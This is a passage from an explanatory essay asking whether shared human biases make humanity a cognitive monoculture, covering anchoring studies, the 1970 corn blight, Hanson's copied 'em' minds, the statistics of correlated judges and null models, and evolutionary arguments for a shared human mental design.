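# Is humanity already a cognitive monoculture? Shared biases, human variation and populations of copied minds

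## The question and the argument behind it

A cognitive monoculture is a population whose members think so alike that one flaw can make most of them fail together. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, often a single variety, over a large area. Psychologists have found many of the same errors of judgement among people in very different countries, which raises the question of whether humanity is already one.

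The answer matters for digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether they began as human brains or as artificial systems. Anyone with the right access and enough hardware could copy such a mind, so a very large population might consist of copies of a few minds. How much easier that population would be to mislead than humanity is now depends on how much people's differences currently protect them.

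### Cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, meaning that it tends in a predictable direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained the idea in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by comparing it to eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This mostly works, but it tends to make things seem farther away than they are in haze and nearer in very clear air. The direction of the error can therefore be predicted from the weather, whereas random errors would be too high about as often as too low. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people use similar shortcuts to judge probabilities and quantities, and that these are "usually effective" but lead to "systematic and predictable errors".

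One of their examples was anchoring: a number that people meet just before making an estimate pulls the estimate towards it. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested this along with a dozen other well-known effects. They told some participants that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants and others that it has fewer than 5 million, and then asked everyone to estimate the figure. Both statements are true, and neither says much. The first group's estimates averaged about 1 million and the second group's 3 million. The height of Mount Everest gave a similar result. People who heard that it was more than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 on average, and people who heard that it was less than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. (It is about 29,000.)

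The study covered 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American and the rest from countries including Brazil, Malaysia, Turkey and Poland. All four anchoring questions produced the effect in every sample. Klein and colleagues caution that most of the societies were relatively WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), so the samples do not represent humanity as a whole.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, pooled 2,601 measurements and found that, on average, anchors moved a group's mean estimate by 0.825 times the typical spread between individuals. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person in the group with higher estimates would guess higher than roughly 80% of the other group. That is a large effect by the standards of psychology, though the two groups still overlap a good deal. The effect shrinks or vanishes when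 the anchor is a random number.

Whether anchoring is an error is debatable. A person who hears that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet might reasonably assume that the speaker picked a figure near the truth, and the weak effect of random numbers fits that explanation. For the question of monoculture, though, it matters more that anchoring is predictable than whether it is irrational. Whoever chooses the number can choose which way a crowd of strangers will shift their estimates. An input that reliably leads a mind to believe or act against its own interests or standards is an exploit, and a misleading anchor is a mild example.

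### Monoculture and the corn blight of 1970

The standard example of a monoculture failing is the southern corn leaf blight epidemic that struck the United States in 1970. To produce hybrid corn seed, companies cross two parent lines and have to stop one of them from pollinating itself. They used to pay people to pull off the tassels, which carry the pollen, by hand. In the 1940s breeders discovered a mitochondrial trait, called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, that leaves a plant without working pollen and so makes this labour unnecessary. Breeders put the trait into more and more of their best lines through the 1960s. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn carried it, according to Bauer in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

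The same gene also made the plants unusually susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. The gene's users did not know this when they adopted it. The new race spread through Florida and the other southeastern states between late February and June. Wet winds then carried its spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

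Bauer estimates that the harvest fell about 700 million bushels (about 15%) short of the forecast 4.8 billion, partly because of drought. More recently, Balint-Kurti and Pataky estimated the loss at about 16% of the crop, worth around $8 billion in today's money, in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). Some fields lost nearly their entire crop.

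The gap between 85–90% and 15% arose because the weakness shared by nearly the whole crop set only an upper limit on the damage, and how close the damage came to that limit depended on other conditions. Bauer says an epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and weather that suits the pathogen, and that the disaster would not have happened if any one of these had been missing. In the western Corn Belt, drought held the blight back. In 1971 the fungus returned earlier in the season, but more farmers had planted resistant seed and a cool, dry summer slowed the disease, so the epidemic lasted only one year.

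The American corn crop was not a single variety either. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes a warning from the plant pathologist Art Hooker in the spring of 1970 that the hybrids came from many different inbred lines and varied genetically, but had essentially uniform cytoplasm. That shared cytoplasm made the crop vulnerable despite its other genetic variation.

The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) generalizes this point. It defines genetic vulnerability as a crop's uniform susceptibility to a hazard because of its genes, and adds that plants can be quite different overall and still be vulnerable if they share one susceptible trait. The American chestnut was genetically varied, yet a fungus virtually destroyed it. The council calls such cases unusual and says the victims are more often closely related varieties that depend on the same gene for resistance.

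Balint-Kurti and Pataky describe the blight epidemic as the unlucky result of a useful invention, rejecting the view, often found in textbooks, that breeders blundered by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. If they are right, the precedent is more troubling, because sensible people can spread a weakness through a whole population before anything reveals it.

In the comparison with minds, a bias common to everyone corresponds to the susceptible trait, and an exploit that works on that bias corresponds to the fungus. Whatever lets the exploit reach many people at once, such as a broadcast or a rumour, corresponds to the weather.

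### Copied minds

The fullest description of a society of copied minds is *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. In Hanson's account, a machine scans the brain in fine detail, and a fast computer runs a model with the same connections. The em has the mental habits and style of the original, the person who was scanned. Anyone with spare hardware can then copy the em. Each copy starts with the same memories and habits, then diverges as it has its own experiences. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan.

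Economic incentives would then narrow the range of people who are copied. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the book gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers, which must now find a thousand people but with ems could copy one very good, very hard-working person a thousand times. Every other employer could do the same, so there would be little reason to copy anyone but the best in each field. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes the outcome as a few hundred to perhaps a thousand uploaded brains, with possibly billions or even trillions of copies of each. In a 2016 critique at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan stresses that the originals would be a hand-picked group.

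Three other details of Hanson's scenario affect how alike the copies would be. Most work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by the time it is over, so they have only hours to diverge. Training is cheapest when one em learns a job and employers then copy it, so the copies share the same training as well as the same brain. Nobody in the scenario understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks, so ems would keep the ordinary human biases of their originals.

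In Hanson's scenario, work teams would mix different thinking styles and sources of information. According to Reason, he considers a thousand originals enough to supply all the variation the economy needs. That may or may not be enough variation to keep a population from failing all at once.

All of this is a scenario rather than an ordinary forecast. Hanson assumes that brain emulation becomes cheap, then applies standard findings from physics, economics and other fields to work out a self-consistent picture. He estimates at least a 30% chance that his analysis will usefully inform what happens if his main assumptions hold, and at least a 10% chance overall. Fitch's interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, cites his odds of a completely accurate forecast as less than one in a thousand.

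Hanson assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and progress since 2016 has made that hard to believe. But the question of monoculture depends on only one feature of his scenario, a vast population descended from a small number of originals. Artificial systems that were never human brains could have that feature too.

### The argument

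The case for thinking that humanity is already a monoculture, and so has little to lose from copying, comes down to four claims.

1. Nearly all humans share the same biases.
2. So one exploit could work on nearly everyone.
3. The variation that remains among humans protects little.
4. So a population of copies made from a few originals would be barely worse off than humanity is now.

Claim 1 is based on results like those for anchoring, and on the fact that humans are a single species with one general kind of brain. Claim 2 adds that if people everywhere have the same weak spot, a propagandist or swindler has to find it only once. Similarly, the National Research Council notes that a pest has to overcome only one genotype in a field planted with one variety, but many in a mixed planting.

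The argument depends mostly on claim 3. People differ in what they know and want, but according to the argument, not in the ways that would protect them from shared errors. The corn hybrids of 1970 came from many lines, but this did not save them from a fungus that attacked what they had in common. The chestnut is a more troubling precedent because breeders had not reduced its genetic diversity at all. Disagreeing about politics, religion and how to raise children would not stop two people from both guessing too low after hearing the same low number.

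If that is right, claim 4 follows. Copying does harm by removing whatever protection variety gives. If variety gives almost none, copying does almost no harm, and a trillion copies of a thousand people would be about as easy to mislead as eight billion humans already are.

### The opposing view

Someone can accept that biases are everywhere and still reject the conclusion, because a bias can shift the average in every sample while the people in each sample differ greatly. Some people hardly shift, and others already know the answer to the question, such as the population of Chicago. An exploit's holdouts, the people on whom it fails, may matter far out of proportion to their number. They can notice and report the problem, and they keep doing properly the work that others now do badly. Pooling a group's judgements also partly cancels errors that differ from person to person.

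Evidence from farming also supports this side. According to the National Research Council, traditional mixed plantings suffered epidemics, but the rate of loss varied within them. American growers could respond in 1971 partly because resistant seed still existed. The council also remarked that cases like the chestnut are unusual, which is a reason not to treat the chestnut as the model for human beings.

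On this view, differences between people keep most errors from affecting everyone, and copying removes those differences. If an exploit fails on one person in ten, some 800 million people resist it. In a population copied from a single original, it works on everyone or no one, depending on who the original was. Using more originals would soften this, but the copies of each one would still almost all succumb or almost all resist.

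Copies of one person would also have far more in common than members of the same species do. Along with the biases all humans share, a billion copies would all inherit every blind spot peculiar to their original, including the ones that other people used to catch and correct. Corn became vulnerable in much the same way. Texas-type male sterility did not threaten the national harvest while few plants carried it. It became a threat because breeders found it useful and spread it to almost every field.

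## What it means for a bias to be shared, and how sharing is measured

The argument that humanity is already a monoculture begins with the claim that nearly all humans share the same biases. "Share" could mean that the human average leans one way, that the average leans that way in every society, or that every person does. Each of these claims implies the ones before it but not the ones after it, so a bias can appear in every society's average without affecting every person.

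### Three meanings of "universal"

Imagine three possible societies of ten people each, and a misleading question that tends to push answers upward. The table gives invented figures for how many points each person's answer shifts.

| World | Society A | Society B | Society C | Average of all 30 | People pushed upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | all ten +12 | all ten +9 | all ten −3 | +6 | 20 |
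| Mixed | seven +10, three 0 | seven +10, three 0 | four +10, six 0 | +6 | 18 |
| Uniform | all ten +6 | all ten +6 | all ten +6 | +6 | 30 |

The average bias across all people is the same in all three worlds. But the question backfires on an entire society in the split world and has no effect on 12 of the 30 people in the mixed world, so a swindler could rely on it only in the uniform world. The mixed world is the easiest to misread. Its average bias is positive in every society, which a cross-cultural psychologist might well call universal, yet the question misleads fewer people there than in the split world.

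Anchoring experiments mostly cannot show whether the bias affects everyone equally or only some people. Klein and colleagues found the effect in every sample, but each participant heard only one version of the question about Chicago, so the study did not measure how far any one person's answer moved. The average shift would be the same if everyone moved by that amount or if half of them moved twice as far and the other half did not move.

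The next claim in the argument, that one exploit could work on nearly everyone, needs something close to the uniform world. On this evidence, the opening claim is well supported only in a sense too weak to support that next claim. Even a bias that is true of every person need not be uniform. Everyone might shift upward, some by one point and others by twenty, and an exploit that needed a shift of ten would fail on many of them.

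### The three parts of an error

One person's error also has parts, and they behave differently when people pool their judgements. In their study of guessing contests at Dutch casinos, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, write the error of a single guess as

x = μ + u + v

Here x is the error, the difference between the guess and the truth. The shared bias, μ, is the population's average error on that question. The personal bias, u, is the difference between this person's average error and the population's. The momentary noise, v, is the rest of the error, and it changes each time the person guesses again.

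Suppose a bull weighs 600 kg and people on average guess 30 kg too high. If Maria guessed many times, her average would be 50 kg lower than other people's. This morning her guess is, by chance, 10 kg above her own average, so she says 590 kg. Her error is +30 − 50 + 10 = −10 kg, which is small only because larger errors offset each other.

Now average the guesses of T different people. Each guess contains the same μ, so the average contains all of it. The personal biases point in different directions, and so does the noise. The average of T independent quantities has only 1/T of the variance of a single one. If τ² is the variance of personal bias across people and σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error of the average is

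many people: μ² + (τ² + σ²) / T

Take instead t guesses from one person, or one guess each from t fresh copies of that person. Every guess contains the same μ and the same u. Only the noise differs, so only the noise shrinks. For an original picked at random, the expected squared error is

one person, or copies of one person: μ² + τ² + σ² / t

Suppose the shared bias is 30 kg, the typical personal bias 40 kg and the typical noise 20 kg. A single guess is then typically off by about 54 kg, the square root of 900 + 1,600 + 400. Averaging guesses from an enormous crowd reduces the error to 30 kg, but if the crowd is made up of copies of one person, the error falls to 50 kg, about 4 kg less than for a single guess. In the casino contests, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise, so averaging unlimited guesses from one person is about as accurate as averaging one guess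 each from one and a half people.

Those figures are typical, but the result depends heavily on who is copied. Copies of Maria would settle on 580 kg and be more accurate than the crowd, while copies of someone who leans 50 kg high would settle on 680 kg. The formulas also treat copies as one person guessing again. Copies that had lived apart for years would have developed differences that would partly cancel. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), which models judges who may be both biased and correlated, also uses squared error but warns that other measures, such as the average absolute error, can change the conclusions.

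A crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. With the bull, that is 2,900 − 2,000 = 900. Adding wild guesses scattered evenly around the group's average would not reduce the crowd's error, because they would raise the members' average squared error by exactly as much as they raise the variance.

Whether a bias is shared or personal depends on the population. Every copy of Maria has her −50 kg bias, so in a population of her copies it is part of the shared bias, which becomes 30 − 50 = −20 kg. The copies disagree only through noise, and they can't detect their shared bias by comparing answers. People can't detect humanity's shared 30 kg bias that way either. Comparing their guesses shows how much they differ, which depends on u and v, but finding μ requires weighing the bull.

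### How many independent minds a crowd is worth

When people share a bias, their errors are correlated over many questions, so where one person guesses too high, others tend to as well. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

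The number is easy to derive if all n judges have errors with the same variance, s², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is n times s², plus ρs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of minds:

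m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses it to measure how many independent votes a panel of AI models provides. Each judge counts as a full vote when ρ is 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote when ρ is 1. For values in between, m rises towards a limit of 1/ρ as judges are added.

| Number of judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
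|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 billion | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlation between human forecasters. The average judgement of all humanity would then be as good as that of ten independent minds at 0.1, or about three at 0.3. Most of the benefit comes from the first few people. At 0.3, ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent minds, out of a possible 3.3.

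The range is uncertain. Spiro attributes it to a 2014 paper, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, but an unpublished draft on the same subject by the same researchers points to higher correlations. That draft, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), pooled some 31,700 numerical estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 economists' forecasts of American economic indicators. The average of everyone's answers had 63% of the average judge's error in the laboratory data and 79% among the economists. The average of thirty independent, unbiased judges would have had about 18%.

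Squaring the two percentages gives correlations of very roughly 0.4 and 0.6, which make the crowds equivalent to about 2.5 and 1.6 independent minds. The conversion is crude because it starts from absolute errors and counts any constant bias as correlation. Even so, it is hard to reconcile those figures with a correlation of 0.1, which would be equivalent to ten independent minds. Ten therefore looks optimistic for humanity, at least on questions of this kind.

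The effective number describes only the accuracy of an average, so a value of three or ten doesn't imply that there are only that many kinds of people. A great many people can still resist an exploit even if the average of eight billion answers is no more accurate than the average of three.

### One question and many questions

A shared bias is enough to produce a correlation across questions, even when people have not influenced each other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) explains the difference for AI models that estimate quantities, and the same reasoning applies to people.

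On a single question, everybody's error contains the same shared bias, μ, which is a constant and so cannot correlate with anything. The remaining parts, u and v, are independent from person to person as long as nobody has conferred. People's errors on that question are therefore uncorrelated, even though the crowd is centred on the wrong answer. Across a few hundred questions, μ is high on some and low on others, and everybody's errors rise and fall with it, so the errors are correlated.

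If A is the variance of the shared bias from question to question, the correlation between two people's errors is the shared fraction of the total variance:

different people: ρ = A / (A + τ² + σ²)

Two copies of one person have the personal bias in common as well. If personal biases also vary from question to question, then

copies of one person: ρ = (A + τ²) / (A + τ² + σ²)

Suppose the bull is typical of many questions, with a shared bias of around 30 kg that is sometimes upward and sometimes downward. The correlation is then 900/2,900, or 0.31, between people and 2,500/2,900, or 0.86, between copies. Averaging can therefore make a crowd of people as accurate as at most 3.2 independent minds, and a crowd of copies as accurate as at most 1.2. If averaging were the only protection that variety gave, replacing humanity with copies of one random person would lose two minds' worth of accuracy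 rather than eight billion. This supports the monoculture argument, but only for averages.

People who have never met can get the same questions wrong because they rely on the same evidence. On hazy days, for instance, people overestimate distances because objects look blurred. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the agreement between judges and treats correlation among the cues they use as the central factor.

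Correlation misses a bias that never changes. If everybody guessed 20% too low on every question, their remaining errors could still be uncorrelated. The formula would then count every judge in full, even though the crowd's answer was 20% too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat this constant bias separately and show that no mean, median or trimmed mean, however many answers go into it, can bring the expected squared error below A plus the square of the constant bias.

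A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has checked a few answers against the truth, but a varying bias is much harder to correct. The casino crowd's typical guess was 19% too low one year, 32% too low the next and 86% too high the year after that. Anyone who had learnt from the first two contests to adjust the crowd's guess upward would have made the third guess worse.

### Alike compared with what?

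Correlated errors do not prove that minds share a flaw. Two perfect weather forecasters would both give a 70% chance of rain on a day when 70% is exactly right. If it stays dry, both are out by 70 points, and if it rains, both are out by 30. Over a year their errors correlate perfectly, though neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation among economists' errors probably arises this way, since nobody foresees every recession.

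Anyone who says that minds are too alike therefore has to say how alike they should be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) calls that standard a null model, which describes how much respondents would agree if they answered independently. The paper studies AI models, but the mathematics applies to any set of respondents and questions.

The simplest null model predicts agreement from accuracy alone, so differences in question difficulty can look like excess agreement. If two people each get 80% of questions right, the model predicts that they will both be right, or both be wrong, on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Suppose the real figure is 76%. If half the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and each person has a 60% chance on each of the others, accuracy is still 80%, but independent answers would match 76% of the time, which accounts for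 the whole excess.

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty when measuring agreement among language models. They used the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to 11,994 harder ones. Earlier researchers, whose null models allowed for ability but not difficulty, had found a great deal of excess agreement. Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates each respondent's ability and each question's difficulty from the table of right and wrong answers. When they let difficulty vary, the excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The analysis gave each answer option its own difficulty, so it attributed the appeal of a tempting wrong answer to the question rather than to the models that chose it.

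In their second experiment, the researchers kept the null model fixed and changed the population. One part used 57 small prediction programs, trained to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, programs that combine many decision trees. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the excess correlation was little more than noise, even though one would expect forty versions of the same method to err alike. The excess correlation emerged as they added programs of two other types and then 25 artificial respondents whose successes were independent.

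The forests' answers had not changed. Jo and colleagues write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". When all the respondents fail the same questions, the method rates those questions as hard, and only a respondent who passes them can correct the rating.

They also prove that a rich enough null model can explain away any agreement. For each question, let the model include a hidden factor that sets a respondent's probability of answering correctly to 1 if they got it right and 0 if they didn't. Given these factors, every answer is certain, and certain outcomes are independent of one another, so the model reproduces the observed pattern exactly. Nobody would seriously propose such a model, but adding dimensions of ability to a null model brings it closer to this extreme. As the researchers added more of them, the unexplained correlation in their data fell towards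 zero.

Jo and colleagues advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds what a null model should be allowed to explain, to try several reasonable ones, and to look for the reason when the results differ. When they did this with the 451 models, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers better than their abilities, and concluded that some monoculture was real. A null model that treated common origin as one more kind of ability would have excluded that monoculture by definition.

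Humans are in much the same position as the forty forests. People call a question hard when most people fail it. Suppose nearly everyone gets a puzzle about probability wrong. The puzzle may be hard for any mind of similar power, or it may trigger a flaw that humans share. Human scores fit both explanations. The direction of the errors helps a little, because a lack of information alone should scatter guesses on both sides of the truth, whereas a bias pushes them to one side. But misleading evidence would also push any sensible mind to one side.

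Whether a shared error comes from a flaw in human thinking or from a hard question affects the remedy, though it makes no difference to the people exploited through it. A different kind of mind could catch a peculiarly human mistake but might do no better against evidence that misleads everyone.

The problem is smaller when comparing humanity with a population of copies. Both groups can answer the same questions under the same conditions, so one null model can serve for both. But question difficulty has to be estimated from a mixed group of humans and copies. If it were estimated from the copies alone, every blind spot of the original would count as a hard question, and the copies' shared errors would look independent.

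### Looking from outside

The simplest outside check is to use an instrument. Weighing the bull reveals the crowd's shared bias about its weight, and measuring distances with a tape would reveal how haze affects people's judgements of them. We can check a forecast by waiting for the event. But many of the questions that interest propagandists, such as what is fair or whether a cause is worth dying for, can't be settled with an instrument.

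Mistakes shared by most people can't be measured if the majority's answer is treated as correct. Kohli used three sets of short reasoning problems about everyday sentences and took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The human effective numbers Kohli lists are about 4 to 6. But a problem that misled 80 of the 100 people would be recorded as 80 right answers and 20 errors. Because this method always scores the majority as right, the figures can't be evidence against the idea that most people share some mistakes.

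Comparisons with other species could in principle help explain why humans share an error. If an animal given the same evidence avoided the error, that would prove that the evidence did not make the error inevitable. It would be less informative if the animal made the same error, because it might have inherited the flaw from an ancestor it shares with humans, or the task might be too hard for any brain. Most tests of human bias also use language, so animals cannot take them.

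AI models can take those tests, but they learnt largely from human writing. Spiro compared three language models' average errors on each topic with those of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the models' errors and the people's errors had a correlation of 0.87 across topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases.

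That may be right, but the evidence is thin. It covers five topics, with only 16 technology questions in the earlier period, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions. People and models were also scored against the same outcomes. If, by chance, unusually few of those 16 technological events happened, both would have looked too optimistic even without a shared bias.

For now, agreement between people and AI models is weak evidence that either is right. Disagreement is more informative. If a model reliably solves a problem that nearly everyone gets wrong, using only the information people had, then a lack of information doesn't explain the human failure.

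## The argument that all human minds share one design

Evolution gives another reason to think people's minds are alike. If nearly everyone inherits the same mental machinery, nearly everyone should share its flaws, including any that nobody has an outside standard for detecting. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that humans share one mental design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gave a shorter version of the argument in his essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). The argument has four steps.

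1. Complex mental abilities depend on many genes working together.
2. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation.
3. Complex machinery therefore lasts only if nearly everyone has the genes for it, so people differ mainly in its settings.
4. Flaws in the shared machinery are therefore shared too.

Tooby and Cosmides argue for the first three. The case for a monoculture needs the fourth as well.

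### How shuffling genes makes people alike

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped its bearers, or their relatives, to reproduce. Adaptations often have many parts that are useless alone. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the womb, the fallopian tubes, the hormone receptors in the brain and the system for producing milk, which together need thousands of genes. They compare such systems to a car engine, which stops working if someone substantially redesigns almost any one part without changing the others. They expect the same of mental abilities such as recognizing objects or identifying food, which feel effortless but take a lot of processing.

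Each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Yudkowsky imagines an ability that needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. Only one person in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), and most of their children would not inherit the full set. The more genes an ability needs, the more common each one must be. If it needed a hundred genes, each carried by 99% of people, only 37% of people would have them all. For 90% of people to have the full set, 99.9% would have to carry each gene.

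Complex machinery can still evolve one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads to nearly everyone. A second gene that works only alongside the first is then useful to nearly everyone, so it spreads too, and a third can build on both. Yudkowsky probably overstates how common the first gene has to be. If one person in five carries it, the second still has, on average, a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough for it to spread if it does no harm to people who lack the first. But many uncommon genes would still hardly ever occur together in one person.

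The same reasoning explains why important traits can have a heritability of zero. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. Genes give humans two legs, but virtually everyone is born with two, so there are no differences for genes to explain. Twin studies, which estimate heritability, therefore reveal little about the traits everyone shares.

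### One floor plan, different materials

If selection makes people so uniform, it is odd that they differ so much genetically. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of this variety to parasites. A microbe can go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, long enough to adapt to that host's chemistry. It can then also infect anyone genetically identical. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new combination of proteins, so the microbes have to adapt again.

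Tooby and Cosmides explain how bodies can be both uniform and varied by describing three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't go on to eat the brick one.

On this theory, sexual reproduction helps protect people from the kind of epidemic that struck genetically uniform American corn in 1970. It does this by varying the materials people's bodies are made from, but the monoculture argument is about the design that people share. A psychological exploit that targets a weakness in that design could work on everyone, while one that depends on the materials might work only on some people. Copies of one person would share both the design and the materials, so they would all be vulnerable to both kinds of exploit.

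The variety in proteins does affect minds, but mostly by producing differences of degree. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for aggression but that some people have a "shorter fuse". They expect tastes, talents, memory and activity levels to vary in a similar way, as if people had started with identical brains and then each received 10,000 microscopic injuries in random places. They cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation is found within a single group, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race" and 7% between "races". So if genes make some people resistant to an exploit, those people are about as likely to live near its victims as on another continent.

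Anthropology partly supports the idea of a common plan. The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a list of human universals, traits so common that, as Yudkowsky puts it, anthropologists don't bother to report them. People in every known society tell stories, joke, marry, make promises, keep secrets and get sexually jealous. But most of the traits on the list are abilities and customs rather than errors. They are also found in every society but not in every person, since every society probably has people with no sense of humour.

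### From shared machinery to shared flaws

The fourth step depends on what kind of thing a bias is. Some features are by-products of an adaptation. Selection favoured bone because it is rigid, and bone happens to be white, so everyone has white bones. A bias could also be a by-product. If judging distance by sharpness is part of how human vision works, misjudging distance in haze comes with it, and everyone should be prone to that error.

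Other biases might depend on a setting, such as how much weight a person gives to a number they have just heard. Those should vary from person to person, as the aggression threshold does. Tooby and Cosmides predict that traits vary more the less they mattered to survival and reproduction, because selection does not remove variation that has little effect on either. Misjudging the distance to a cliff edge could kill someone, but being swayed by a stranger's remark about a city's population would rarely have done so. Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect everyone to be equally prone to every bias found in the laboratory.

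### Where people could still differ

In the essay *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, Kaj Sotala challenges the third step, drawing on *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex machinery since leaving their ancestral environment some 50,000 years ago. But they argue that minor genetic changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects, and they conclude that humanity's psychological unity is probably a myth.

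Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed for such changes. They mention the gene that lets adults in milk-drinking cultures digest milk, and the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria. They also thought that the best threshold for anger might differ somewhat from place to place, although genes would adjust to this very slowly and only in fairly isolated groups. The milk and sickle-cell examples show that a single gene can make a large practical difference, but they are not evidence that any population thinks differently for genetic reasons. Humanity could avoid being a cognitive monoculture without such differences between populations, as long as individuals differ, wherever they live.

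Distinct types can also persist within a species. Males and females are the obvious case, and a population can also settle into a stable mix of individuals who escalate fights and individuals who back down. Tooby and Cosmides accept this but argue that everyone must carry the instructions for both types, with a switch that selects one. The switch for sex is a gene on the Y chromosome in humans and egg temperature in alligators. Tooby and Cosmides expect most psychological switches to respond to circumstances, because a genetic switch would commit a person at conception to a way of behaving that might not suit their later life. Fost (2014) goes further in *Are there psychological species?*, arguing that people differ in the processes they reason with and that these differences are heritable.

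If there are such switches, a shared set of genes doesn't guarantee a shared weakness. Men carry nearly all the genes for building a womb, but they don't develop one, so they can't get diseases of the womb. Similarly, people with the same genes could be vulnerable to quite different exploits.

Learning leaves the largest gap in the argument. Tooby and Cosmides rightly point out that nobody can learn without inborn machinery for learning, but the mathematics of shuffling applies only to genes. Children get a random half of each parent's genes, whereas a teacher can pass on every step of long division. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky conceded that the principle doesn't cover human artefacts and ideas. Reading and running controlled experiments are complex skills that few people or none had for most of history. Someone who has learnt to ask how large a sample was has mental machinery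 that their neighbour may lack. Only measuring societies and individuals can establish how much difference this makes to people's biases.

### Whether a difference of degree can stop an exploit

Even if people differed only in their settings, those differences could protect some of them from manipulation. Suppose everyone has the same mechanism for anger, but the amount of provocation needed to trigger it varies. On an invented scale, these thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. A forged message meant to start a riot, with 60 points of provocation, would enrage 84% of its readers. It would fail to enrage the other 16%, even though they have the same mechanism for anger.

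This protection is weak against a forger who can make the message stronger. At 80 points, only about one reader in 740 would stay calm. But not every exploit is easy to strengthen. A wilder accusation, for instance, might make people angrier, but fewer would believe it.

An exploit that relies on several steps is easier to stop. To join the riot, a reader has to notice the message, understand it, believe it, get angry and leave the house. If each step works on 84% of people and the settings behind the five steps are unrelated, the whole sequence works on 42% (0.84⁵). Tooby and Cosmides expect most inherited settings to be unrelated, because the genes behind them are shuffled separately. So the same multiplication that requires complex machinery to be nearly universal also makes complicated exploits less reliable.

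A population copied from one average reader would lack this spread, except for any differences the copies had developed since. Every copy would have a threshold of 50, so the 60-point message would enrage all of them and a 45-point message would enrage none, though the latter would enrage 31% of the varied population.

### Bloodletting

The best evidence that shared mental machinery leads to shared errors comes from mistaken beliefs that arose independently in different cultures. The most closely studied case is bloodletting, or draining blood to cure a patient, which was one of the main treatments in the West for centuries. George Washington asked his doctors to bleed him heavily when he had a throat infection in 1799. They took about 3.75 litres in ten hours, and he died. National Geographic lists a few conditions that bloodletting does help, such as haemochromatosis, a hereditary disease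 that leaves too much iron in the blood, but doctors used it for almost everything.

In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) compared three possible explanations for the popularity of bloodletting: it worked, prestigious physicians backed it, or people find the idea attractive. To choose between these, they searched eHRAF, a large electronic archive of anthropologists' reports, and found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures across every inhabited continent.

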